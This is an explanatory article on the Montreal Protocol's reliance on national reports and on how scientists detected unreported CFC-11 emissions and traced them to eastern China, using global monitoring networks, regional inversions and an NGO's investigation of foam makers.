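# Treaty bodies that rely on national reports: the unreported CFC-11 emissions and what they suggest for an international AI body

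## How does the Montreal Protocol learn what its members produce?

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its 198 parties are the states that have joined and the European Union. Each government adds up how much of these chemicals its own industry made and traded, and reports the totals to the Ozone Secretariat, a small office of the UN Environment Programme in Nairobi. The Secretariat collects the reports and organises the parties' meetings, but its staff do not measure anything themselves. The other governments judge each party's compliance by the totals it reported. If a treaty body knows only what governments tell it, who notices a false or missing report? An international body for advanced AI would face the same question if it relied on national reports.

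### Why the treaty covers CFC-11

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that industry valued because they do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Because they are so unreactive, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each freed chlorine atom destroys ozone molecules one after another, damaging the layer that keeps much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation from reaching the ground. Scientists warned of this in the early 1970s. They expected more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, and losses in farming and ocean life, according to *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental negotiations. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which calls for shared research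 and monitoring but does not require cuts. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits in September 1987, and later amendments added more chemicals. Developing countries, which the treaty calls Article 5 parties, got extra time to meet the limits.

Manufacturers used CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) mainly to make insulating foam. They mixed it into liquid plastic, and it evaporated as the plastic set, leaving gas-filled bubbles that made the foam light and a very good insulator. The foam went into walls, roofs and refrigerators. Developed countries had to end CFC-11 production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from small exemptions for essential uses.

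Much of that foam is still in place. The CFC-11 that remains in old foam and equipment is called the bank, and it leaks out over decades. The treaty ended production but did not require anyone to remove old foam. CFC-11 in the air is therefore not proof of a breach, and anyone looking for a new, illegal source has to distinguish it from leakage of legally produced gas.

### What a government files each year

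Article 7 requires parties to report what they produce. A new party first files figures for a baseline year, which was 1986 for the first CFCs, and its later limits are percentages of that baseline. It then reports every year.

1. National officials, usually in a small ozone unit inside the environment ministry, ask the country's chemical producers, importers and exporters for their figures. Parties must also license imports and exports of controlled chemicals, which gives the officials a paper trail at the border.
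2. The officials fill in the Secretariat's data forms. The Ozone Secretariat's instructions ask for the production of each controlled chemical, the amount used as feedstock and the amount destroyed. Other forms cover imports and exports. Each row has a space for remarks, in case a number needs explaining.
3. They send the forms in by 30 September of the following year. The parties encourage one another to file by 30 June, because the committee that spends the treaty's aid money also works from these figures.
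4. Secretariat staff apply the treaty's formulas and compare the results with the party's limits.
5. The staff then compile the figures for the Implementation Committee, the ten-party committee that examines possible non-compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's compilation for the Committee's second meeting of 2026 covers the years 2024 and 2025, and 13 of its 16 annexes consist of data that parties filed or that staff derived from their filings. The Committee takes its recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties.

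The formulas are short. Article 1 of the treaty, in the text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), defines the two quantities that the limits apply to:

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a controlled chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical. The treaty subtracts it from production because the used-up chemical can no longer harm the ozone layer. For the same reason, it subtracts chemicals destroyed with a technology that the parties have approved. Recycled and reused material does not count as production either. In the treaty, "consumption" means what a country added to its own supply in a year, whether or not anyone used it.

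Before comparing the results with a limit, the staff weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11. One tonne of CFC-11 therefore counts as one ODP-tonne. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement gases that warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, the staff use tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

These definitions, set out in Article 1, exclude a chemical that is already inside a manufactured product, so the CFC-11 in a foam panel is not counted when the panel crosses a border. Governments also do not report CFC-11 emissions. The main gas whose emissions they do report is HFC-23, a by-product of certain chemical plants, and the parties revised the form for it in 2024, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*. Scientists who measure CFC-11 in the air have no official emissions figure to compare with their measurements,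 so someone first has to estimate how much the bank should be leaking.

### A plant that appears in no report

A hypothetical example shows how little the arithmetic can reveal. Suppose a country may produce and consume up to 400 tonnes of a controlled chemical. Its one declared plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year, of which the owner destroys 50 and a neighbouring factory uses 600 as feedstock. The country also has an undeclared plant that makes 200 tonnes, all sold to local foam makers.

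| Tonnes | In the report | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Destroyed | 50 | 50 |
| Used as feedstock | 600 | 600 |
| Production | 350 | 550 |
| Imports | 100 | 100 |
| Exports | 150 | 150 |
| Consumption | 300 | 500 |
| Limit on each | 400 | 400 |

The country is well over both limits, but its report puts it comfortably under them. A careful official in Nairobi who redoes both calculations will get 350 and 300 again. Last year's figures will look consistent with this year's because they also left out the hidden plant, and the importing country's figures will show the same 150 tonnes. The hidden 200 tonnes never crossed a border, so no other government has a record of them, and import and export licences do not cover them. If the foam makers had bought from a hidden plant abroad and someone had declared the shipments at customs, the two countries' figures would disagree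 and the official would have a reason to ask questions.

The government in the example may have filed its incorrect report in good faith, because the owner of the undeclared plant may be hiding it from the ministry as well.

The declared plant's owner could get the same result by overstating feedstock use. If the owner claims that 800 tonnes went to feedstock when 600 did, reported production falls from 350 tonnes to 150 and reported consumption from 300 to 100, and the figures still add up. To catch that, somebody would have to check the neighbouring factory's purchase records.

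The check is even weaker for CFC-11 after 2010, because a correct report from most countries contains only zeros, and such a report is internally consistent whether or not it is true.

### Who works at the Secretariat, and on what budget

The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025) lists 17 posts, nine professional and eight in general service (administrative and technical support). The staff serve both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. They include a programme officer for data and information systems, another for monitoring and compliance, and a senior lawyer, but no inspectors.

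The Secretariat also has few scientific staff. One person, the Senior Environmental Affairs Officer, has done most of the substantive work on science, as well as supporting the expert panels and managing a research fund. The Secretariat called this "unsustainable" and asked for a junior science officer, at $89,100 for the first half-year. The parties approved $1,830,900 for salaries in 2026, exactly $89,100 less than the Secretariat had proposed, so they appear to have turned the post down for that year.

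The Montreal Protocol's core budget for 2026 is $5,912,612, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). About $2.9 million of it, or 49 per cent, pays for holding meetings and for bringing delegates and experts from developing countries to them. The budget includes $75,000 for consultants but nothing for inspections, audits of national figures or buying measurements. The parties also allowed $100,000 from cash reserves for work on atmospheric monitoring, but that money is for assessing and preparing possible sites for stations, not for running them.

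The Ozone Secretariat's budget is reasonable for its job, which is to circulate the parties' reports and convene their meetings. The parties gave the technical work to other bodies. On the Scientific Assessment Panel, atmospheric scientists report to the parties on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. On the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, industrial and technical experts advise on substitutes and prepare bottom-up estimates, which calculate emissions from reported production, use and leakage. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, and in 2023 the parties topped it up with just under $1 billion for three years.

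### What a filing rate of 194 out of 198 means

By 31 October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had filed their data for 2024. Of those, 170 had met the 30 September deadline, including 74 that filed by the end of June. Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe had not filed, and the parties formally declared them in non-compliance until they do.

The high reporting rate means that nearly every government has someone responsible for collecting the data and that governments take the deadline seriously. It also means that missing reports get noticed, though false reports are harder to detect.

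The reporting rate measures how many forms were received, not whether they are accurate. A country that filed its form but left out a hidden plant would still be counted among the 194 that reported.

Decisions from the same meeting suggest how far a reported figure can be from the truth. Eleven parties asked to correct their past data for baseline years, and the Meeting agreed to every request. Nigeria's HFC consumption for 2020 went from 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 13.3 million. Guinea's consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs, an intermediate generation of substitutes) for 2009 went from 21.77 ODP-tonnes to 1.03. A party has to support such a change with evidence, which staff and the Implementation Committee review, so the corrected figures are probably more reliable than the originals. Still, Guinea's original figure had stood for well over a decade. The revisions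 do not point to cheating. Nigeria benefits from its correction, because a higher baseline gives a country higher limits later, but Brazil's correction lowered its 2022 figure by more than a tenth and so reduced its limits.

### When the figures reveal a breach

The parties adopted a non-compliance procedure in Copenhagen in 1992 and amended it in 1998. Under the procedure, a case can begin in three ways. A government that doubts another's compliance can write to the Secretariat with corroborating information. The Secretariat forwards the letter to the other government within two weeks, and that government has three months to reply. A government that cannot comply despite its best efforts can report itself. Secretariat staff can also raise a possible breach that they notice while preparing their regular report on the parties' data.

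The staff can then request the information they need from the government concerned. If the government does not answer within three months, or if diplomatic contact does not settle the matter, they include it in their report to the Meeting of the Parties and inform the Implementation Committee. They cannot demand documents from a company, enter a plant or take a sample.

The Committee can do somewhat more. Its members are ten parties, two from each of five regions, serving two-year terms, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). They can ask for further information through the Secretariat, try to establish the facts and causes of a case, and recommend steps to the Meeting of the Parties. They can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. The procedure directs them to seek an amicable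 solution, and a member involved in a case takes no part in drafting or adopting the recommendation. Seats on the Committee matter enough to governments that a dispute over one delayed the close of the November 2025 meeting, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, and the parties had to schedule an extra meeting to fill the seat.

The Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision, choosing from a list of three kinds of measure: assistance (item A), a formal caution (item B) and suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade in the chemical concerned (item C). The five findings of non-compliance with production or consumption limits from November 2025 show how the list is applied. HCFC figures are in ODP-tonnes and HFC figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

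| Party | What it reported | Its limit | What the Meeting did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 21.61 of HCFC production (2024) | 17.9 | Suspended its HCFC trade with other parties |
| Mali | 1,773,126 of HFC consumption (2024) | 399,935 | Invited a baseline correction or a plan of action; kept aid going |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 45,975 of HFC consumption (2024) | 25,280 | Asked for a revised plan; cautioned it; kept aid going |
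| Tajikistan | 457,613 of HFC consumption (2023) | 424,270 | Asked for a plan; cautioned it; kept aid going |
| Zambia | 857,857 of HFC consumption (2024) | 699,513 | Asked for an explanation; cautioned it; kept aid going |

Every number in the second column came from the government that was in breach. The parties mostly offered help and asked for a plan. This makes sense if they want governments to keep reporting honestly, because a government that expected punishment would have a reason to misreport its figures.

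North Korea's case shows that the parties check reported figures closely but depend on the country to supply them. For 2021 it reported HCFC production of 24.81 ODP-tonnes against a commitment of 24.80, and consumption of 58.03 against 58.00. The parties recorded even the production excess of a hundredth of a tonne and asked for an explanation. Larger overruns followed, which the government did not explain despite repeated reminders, and in November 2025 the parties moved to suspend its trade. Trade can resume once North Korea returns to compliance, which will be judged from the data it reports under Article 7 unless the parties decide otherwise.

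Only governments and the Secretariat can start a case under the non-compliance procedure, so outside scientists cannot. They can write to the Secretariat in Nairobi, and the Committee may consider the information if the Secretariat passes it on. They can also publish their findings, or persuade their own government to make a submission against another. A submission has to name a country and supply corroboration, and a measurement of gas in the air is often not enough to do either. The Scientific Assessment Panel can carry findings to the parties, but it assesses the atmosphere and does not rule on whether a government has kept its obligations. So when atmospheric scientists published evidence in 2018 of CFC-11 emissions that the reported figures could not explain, they could not file a case, and any formal response had to come from the governments whose reports were in doubt.

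## How did scientists find CFC-11 emissions that no country had reported?

Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found the emissions by measuring CFC-11 in air far from any factory. They knew roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas, so they could estimate how much the world was releasing each year. That estimate rose after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it. Steve Montzka, the NOAA research chemist who led the work, told Colorado Public Radio (2018) that it was the most surprising thing he had seen in 27 years of these measurements.

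### How NOAA measures the gas

NOAA collects air at 12 remote sites, from Alert in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. About once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, station staff fill a pair of flasks and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Chemists there analyse the air on two instruments with different detectors. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that sample the air several times a day, so NOAA can compare their results with those from the flasks.

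The sites are remote because air near a city mostly reflects what that city emits. By the time air reaches Antarctica or the top of Greenland, it has mixed thoroughly, so a dozen stations are enough to estimate the average for each hemisphere. The measurements are also precise. Two flasks from the same pair typically agree to within 0.25 parts per trillion (p.p.t.), when the concentration is around 230 p.p.t.

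A second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), measures the same gases at its own stations.

### What changed after 2012

Scientists expected the bank to shrink once production had ended. With less old CFC-11 left to leak, the concentration would fall a little faster each year, up to a limit of about 2 per cent a year. That limit depends on how long the gas survives in the atmosphere.

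The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 p.p.t. a year from 2002 to 2012, but the decline then slowed to only 1.0 ± 0.2 p.p.t. a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown. According to NOAA's fact sheet for the paper *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), the concentration should by then have been falling by 2.5 p.p.t. a year.

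The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres widened at the same time. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more of the gas than the south. The gap widens when emissions rise and should have been closing as the bank emptied, but Montzka and his co-authors found that it had grown by 50 per cent. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives the gap as 1.8 p.p.t. in 2012 and 2.9 p.p.t. in 2014–2017. NOAA had last recorded such a slow decline and such a wide gap in the late 1990s, when governments were still reporting production of more than 50 gigagrams (Gg), or 50,000 tonnes, a year.

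More direct evidence came from Mauna Loa Observatory, 3,400 metres up a Hawaiian volcano. In autumn, the wind sometimes brings polluted air there from Eurasia, containing extra HCFC-22 (a refrigerant), dichloromethane (a solvent) and carbon monoxide. HCFC-22 and dichloromethane had risen and fallen together in the observatory's air samples every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The scientists used a weather model to trace where the air had been in the 30 days before each sample, and found that the polluted samples had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia.

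The Mauna Loa result does not depend on any estimate of how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere or on any government's report. It also makes a purely natural explanation unlikely, because a change high in the atmosphere would not make CFC-11 vary in step with a refrigerant and a solvent. But it cannot distinguish new production from a sudden increase in leaks, because old foam in eastern Asia would release CFC-11 into the same polluted air.

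### Calculating emissions from the concentration

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere changes each year by what the world emits minus what the atmosphere destroys. This can be rearranged to give the emissions:

emissions = yearly change in the stock + (stock ÷ lifetime)

The stock is the total mass of CFC-11 in the air, and the lifetime is the average time the gas survives there. Dividing the stock by the lifetime gives the amount destroyed in a year. Montzka and his co-authors used a lifetime of 57.5 years for their main estimate.

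Doing the calculation by hand requires converting a concentration into a mass. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams, so one p.p.t. spread evenly through the atmosphere would weigh about 24 Gg. The gas is scarcer in the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it down, so one p.p.t. measured at the ground corresponds to slightly less. The calculation below uses 23 Gg per p.p.t., which is close enough for a rough estimate, and rounded concentrations.

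| | 2002–2012 | After 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (p.p.t.) | 250 | 230 |
| Stock (Gg) | 5,750 | 5,290 |
| Destroyed each year (Gg) | 100 | 92 |
| Yearly change in concentration (p.p.t.) | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Yearly change in stock (Gg) | −48 | −23 |
| Emissions by hand (Gg a year) | 52 | 69 |
| Emissions in the paper (Gg a year) | 54 ± 3 | 67 ± 3 |

The paper's second figure is an average for 2014–2016. The paper gives an increase of 13 ± 5 Gg a year, or about 25 per cent, while the rough calculation gives 17 Gg. Most of the difference comes from rounding and the choice of years. If the concentration fell by 1.1 p.p.t. a year instead of 1.0, the rough calculation would give emissions of 67 Gg a year, the same as the paper. A change of 0.1 p.p.t. a year in the rate of decline changes the emissions estimate by more than 2 Gg a year, so the measurements have to be very precise.

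The scientists did a more detailed version of the same calculation. They divided the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower air of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, and accounted for the time air takes to move between them. A separate model with 12 boxes gave nearly the same emissions estimate.

The lifetime is the least certain number in the calculation. The best estimate at the time was 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67. Using 52 years in the table raises the two results to about 62 and 79 Gg, but the increase between them is still about 16 Gg. An error in the lifetime would therefore change the estimate of total emissions by a lot but the estimate of the increase by very little, so the claim that emissions rose is much more secure than any figure for the total.

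The calculation uses no national data, so it includes emissions from undeclared factories as well as declared ones. But it gives only one total for the whole world, which includes leaks from the bank.

### Could the atmosphere itself have changed?

Air that sinks from the stratosphere contains less CFC-11 than the air below it. If less of this air came down for a few years, the concentration at the ground would fall more slowly even if emissions had not increased. The scientists tested this explanation more thoroughly than any other but never ruled it out entirely.

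Scientists first compared CFC-11 with CFC-12 and CFC-113, closely related long-lived gases that go through the same circulation. Neither showed a comparable slowdown in its decline. In a 2017 set of slides, *The continued slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues also calculated that if emissions had stayed the same, the exchange of air between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere would have had to weaken by about 20 per cent, almost entirely in the northern hemisphere, to explain the slowdown.

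Slower mixing of air between north and south could explain the wider gap between the hemispheres only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 years to 1.7. Measurements of HCFC-22 and another refrigerant, HFC-134a, suggested that it had changed by less than 10 per cent.

The scientists then ran two detailed computer models of the atmosphere, driven by weather records. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the gap between the hemispheres did not widen. With the full increase from the three-box calculation, the simulated concentration fell too slowly. It came much closer to the measurements when they also repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year. They concluded that emissions had risen and that unusual winds had also contributed to the slower decline.

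This led to the paper's main caveat, that the increase of 13 Gg a year could be overstated by as much as 50 per cent and might have been only 6 or 7 Gg. The scientists did not offer a corrected number because the models disagreed with one another and the weather records had errors.

Later work mostly removed this doubt. Chipperfield and colleagues reported an analysis that combined the NOAA and AGAGE measurements and corrected for the effects of the winds. It found that emissions increased by 13 ± 7 Gg a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, a wide range that still excludes zero. The panel judged it unlikely that winds accounted for around half of the original estimate.

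### Leaks, by-products and faulty instruments

The bank was the obvious place to look for the extra CFC-11, since it held far more than was needed to explain the rise. Montzka and colleagues used an estimate that the bank held 1,420 Gg in 2008. Emissions that year were 55 Gg, a little under 4 per cent of the bank. Subtracting the emissions in between leaves about 960 Gg in 2016, when emissions were 68 Gg, or 7 per cent of the bank. If governments had reported their production correctly, the share of the bank leaking each year must have almost doubled.

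The scientists thought this very unlikely. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but they expected any increase to be slow and to start in developed countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s. Emissions from the United States had fallen between 2008 and 2014. NOAA also believed that little CFC-11 remained in stockpiles outside foam, so there was not much to sell or use.

The argument from a doubled leakage rate depends on the estimate of the bank, which was probably too low. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone*, found a larger bank than recent international assessments had assumed. With a larger bank, a lower leakage rate would produce the same emissions. But a larger bank does not explain why emissions rose by about a third between 2012 and 2014, because old foam all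 over the world would still have had to start leaking a third faster within two years. Chipperfield and colleagues also concluded that the bank was an unlikely source of the increase.

Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident, for example when they produce HCFC-22. This would fit the Mauna Loa measurements, in which CFC-11 rose and fell with HCFC-22. But the scientists expected the quantities to be small and thought factories would capture most of the gas and recycle or destroy it. The timing does not fit well either, since air with extra HCFC-22 had been reaching Hawaii since at least 2009 without extra CFC-11. Governments must also report accidental production, so a large accidental source would still have been missing from some country's report.

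Natural sources and a faulty instrument can both be ruled out as explanations for the rise. Air trapped in polar snow from before the industry existed contains practically no CFC-11, so volcanoes and other natural sources do not emit significant amounts. A scientist interviewed for Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia* pointed out that a faulty instrument would not have affected all three NOAA systems in the same way. Later estimates from the NOAA and AGAGE networks both showed a rise, though of different sizes, at 11 ± 3 and 17 ± 3 Gg a year respectively. A satellite instrument recorded a similar slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11.

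The scientists inferred unreported production by elimination, after finding serious problems with each alternative explanation. They had not seen a factory or a shipment, so it was reasonable for them to write that their results "suggest" new production.

### Why it took more than five years

Emissions started to rise in 2013, and the paper came out in May 2018. Some of the delay was unavoidable. The decline in concentration normally varied by about 0.3 p.p.t. from one year to the next, equivalent to roughly 7 Gg of emissions. A smaller increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation unless it lasted several years. The estimate for 2013, 58.7 ± 5.3 Gg, barely differed from the average of the previous decade. The estimate for 2014, 68.9 ± 2.3 Gg, was clearly higher, but the method needs data up to the middle of the following year, so nobody could have calculated it before mid-2015.

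NOAA's scientists were discussing the slowdown by 2016. In *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, the abstract of a talk, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues asked whether emissions or the stratosphere was responsible. They called an increase in emissions "improbable", because global production had been essentially zero since 2007. In the slides, they calculated that emissions had increased by about 30 per cent, or 18 Gg a year, and wrote that this was very difficult to understand given past compliance with the treaty.

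The scientists had no particular reason to distrust the parties' reports, since governments had complied well with the treaty for decades. The stratosphere was also a plausible alternative explanation that deserved to be checked. Still, the inaccurate reports probably made the scientists slower to believe their own measurements. If they had known nothing about reported production, they would have suspected an increase in emissions first.

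At a large European geoscience conference in 2017, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues asked again, in *On the unsteady decline of atmospheric CFC-11*, whether emissions of a banned chemical were increasing. In another abstract that year, Montzka and colleagues still described the cause of the unsteady decline as unclear, but by then they were running the detailed atmospheric models that would show that winds alone could not explain it. *Nature* received their paper on 7 November 2017, accepted it on 19 March 2018 and published it online on 16 May. Peer review and publication took about six months of the five years.

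CFC-11 had been declining more slowly than projected since about 2002, which was an earlier sign that something was wrong. Comparing the paper's estimates with the production that governments reported shows this lag.

| Year | Emissions calculated from measurements (Gg) | Production reported (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 89.0 | 55.9 |
| 2002 | 54.4 | 31.8 |
| 2007 | 51.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012 | 50.9 | 0.3 |
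| 2014 | 68.9 | 0.1 |

Reported production fell almost to zero between 2002 and 2012, but emissions barely changed. The assessments had projected that the decline in concentration would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over this period, but it did not speed up. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the expected decline of 2.5 p.p.t. a year in 2015–2017 corresponds to emissions of only about 35 Gg a year, half of what the measurements implied. The excess over the projections was therefore much larger than 13 Gg a year. In the 2017 slides, Montzka and colleagues estimated that 50 to 150 Gg of CFC-11 was unaccounted for if the anomaly dated from 2002.

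This did not raise an alarm because there was an innocent explanation. Nobody knew exactly how much CFC-11 was in old foam or how fast it was escaping. If this bank was larger than people thought, or leaked at a rate that changed slowly, emissions could have stayed level for ten years without new production. The scientists made this point in 2017, and Lickley and colleagues' larger estimate of the bank later supported it. The concentration was also still falling every year, as the treaty intended, and an overly optimistic projection is little reason to accuse anyone. Assessments in 2011 and 2014 also made new projections from the latest data, which probably made the gap look smaller each time.

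Small differences between the networks also made the long-term trend harder to interpret. From 2008 to 2012, one of NOAA's sets of measurements showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 p.p.t. a year faster than AGAGE's did, equivalent to a difference of nearly 5 Gg a year in emissions. The disagreement became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016.

The slowdown after 2012 was harder to explain away because it was sudden and because the hemispheric gap and the Mauna Loa measurements changed at the same time. If the same extra production had begun gradually in 2002, scientists could have kept attributing it to old foam for much longer. Even in 2018, Montzka and colleagues could say only that the new emissions probably came from eastern Asia, without identifying a country.

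## How was the source traced to eastern China?

Scientists traced most of the rise they could locate to eastern China, using two island stations downwind of it. In May 2019, a year after the global finding, they combined the stations' readings with weather data and calculated that the region's CFC-11 emissions had roughly doubled. By then, campaigners and journalists had found Chinese foam makers who said they used the banned gas. The Chinese government agreed that some companies were breaking the law but disputed the amount.

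### Pollution plumes at Gosan and Hateruma

NOAA's remote sites are of little use for locating a source, because scientists need stations close enough to industry for polluted air to arrive before it has mixed into the wider atmosphere. One such station, Gosan, is on Jeju Island, off the south coast of Korea, and belongs to the AGAGE network. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs another on Hateruma, a small island at the far south-western end of Japan. Both measure the air many times a day.

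The instruments record the background concentration when the wind comes off the open ocean. Wind from an industrial region makes the reading jump, then fall back as the plume passes. The size of the jump depends on how much the region emits and how far the plume has spread. Matthew Rigby, the University of Bristol chemist who led the work, told the earth science magazine Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse the further it travels.

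The scientists described their search in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. After the global finding, they checked records from monitoring stations around the world. Most were in North America and Europe, and their readings were consistent with slowly declining emissions nearby. But at Gosan and Hateruma, the spikes had been growing since 2013. The two stations had therefore been recording the new emissions for about five years before the global finding gave scientists a strong reason to look for them there.

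### Working backwards from a reading to a map

Bigger spikes can also come from a change in the wind, so the scientists had to work out where each plume had been. A transport model does this in the same way as the weather model behind the Mauna Loa result. It also calculates how long the air spent near the ground over each area, where it could pick up emissions. The result is a sensitivity, the amount by which the reading would rise for each gigagram a year that the area emits. For every reading,

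reading above background = (sensitivity to A × emissions from A) + (sensitivity to B × emissions from B) + … + error

The station's measurements give the left-hand side of the equation, and the transport model gives the sensitivities. Solving for the unknown emissions is called an inversion. An invented example with two regions and two days shows how it works.

| | Sensitivity to A (p.p.t. per Gg a year) | Sensitivity to B (p.p.t. per Gg a year) | Reading above background (p.p.t.) |
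|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Thursday | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4 |

The readings from both days fit only if A emits 10 Gg a year and B emits 2. A third region, C, whose air reached the station on neither day, has a sensitivity of zero in both rows, so it could emit nothing or 50 Gg a year without changing the readings.

Real inversions use thousands of readings and many small areas, and the sensitivities contain errors because weather records do. Many different maps would then fit the data about equally well. Scientists usually deal with this by starting from a first guess of the emissions and choosing the map that makes the following sum as small as possible:

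Σ (measured − predicted reading)² ÷ (error of reading)² + Σ (emissions − first guess)² ÷ (uncertainty of guess)²

The first part penalises a map that fits the readings poorly, and the second penalises one that strays from the guess without good reason. The readings largely determine the answer for places that air often crosses on its way to a station, while the answer stays close to the guess for places it rarely crosses.

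### What Rigby and colleagues found

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two transport models and four statistical methods to estimate that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China rose from 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2014–2017. The increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

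The ± 3.0 is one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 1 per cent chance that emissions did not rise and about a 16 per cent chance that they rose by less than 4 Gg. The range is also fairly cautious, because the errors in the two periods would combine to about 2.1 if they were independent.

Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, reported in *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) that all four sets of results showed the largest changes in Shandong and Hebei. Four research groups had developed the methods separately, so a mistake in one group's method is unlikely to explain the result. But the groups relied on the same two stations, so their agreement would not reveal a problem with the readings.

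Rigby and his co-authors attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China. The range is wide partly because the global rise is uncertain. Eastern China's increase of 7 Gg a year is 64 per cent of the NOAA network's estimate of the global rise (11 Gg) and 41 per cent of AGAGE's (17 Gg). On those figures, between 4 and 10 Gg a year of the rise had no known location. The scientists found no significant increase from other countries in eastern Asia, or from any other region where they had enough data to detect one.

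### Why old foam was an unlikely source

Like the Mauna Loa measurements, an inversion cannot distinguish new production from leaking foam. Rigby and colleagues therefore had to argue separately that the bank of existing CFC-11 was not responsible, and concluded only that new production and use was "likely".

The main reason for doubting that demolition explained the whole rise was the rise's size and speed. Rigby told Caixin that demolition had been predicted to increase worldwide emissions over about 20 years by less than emissions from eastern China alone had risen in four or five. He said demolition might be contributing but was too small to account for the full increase.

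Some of the experts Caixin interviewed suggested that the gas came from scrap refrigerators shipped to China from other countries. Feng reports in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had already calculated, for a similar idea, that releasing 13,000 tonnes a year would be like disposing of 13 million large refrigerators annually. At that rate, eastern China's extra 7,000 tonnes would require 7 million more refrigerators a year than before, all losing their gas. Somebody would probably have noticed a scrap trade of that size.

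### What the two stations could not show

The inversion could not identify a factory. Caixin reported that weather patterns and the small number of stations made it hard to locate sources more precisely than by province, and Rigby told Eos that he could not yet tell whether the gas came from one place or several.

The map also could not distinguish where companies made CFC-11 from where they used it. Gas escapes from the chemical plant, the workshop that blows the foam and, later, the foam itself. If a plant in another province sold its whole output to foam makers in Shandong, much of the gas would appear on the map as Shandong's. The two illegal producers that the Chinese authorities reported in the summer of 2018 were in Henan and Liaoning. Those provinces border the area the scientists identified, but neither is one of the two they named.

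The stations also could not detect emissions from large areas, like region C in the example. In their Dialogue Earth article, the scientists wrote that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. The location of Gosan and Hateruma was therefore lucky, and the failure to find other sources is weak evidence that there were none in most of the developing world.

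### Foam makers who admitted using CFC-11

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, started looking for the source as soon as the global finding came out. Posing as buyers on online business platforms, its researchers contacted 25 Chinese companies that made rigid polyurethane foam or supplied its raw materials. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. Companies told the researchers that most Chinese foam makers still used the gas because it was better and cheaper. EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) covers the 18 companies, which were spread across ten provinces, and concludes that using CFC-11 was common practice in the industry.

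The 18 admissions are good evidence that illegal use was not confined to one town or one supplier. They are weaker evidence about the whole industry, because EIA chose the companies itself and a salesman talking to a possible customer has reasons to exaggerate. In November 2018 EIA added laboratory tests of foam samples from three of the companies, and all of them found CFC-11, as Caixin reported. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* describes the tests as independent. They did not show how much CFC-11 the industry used.

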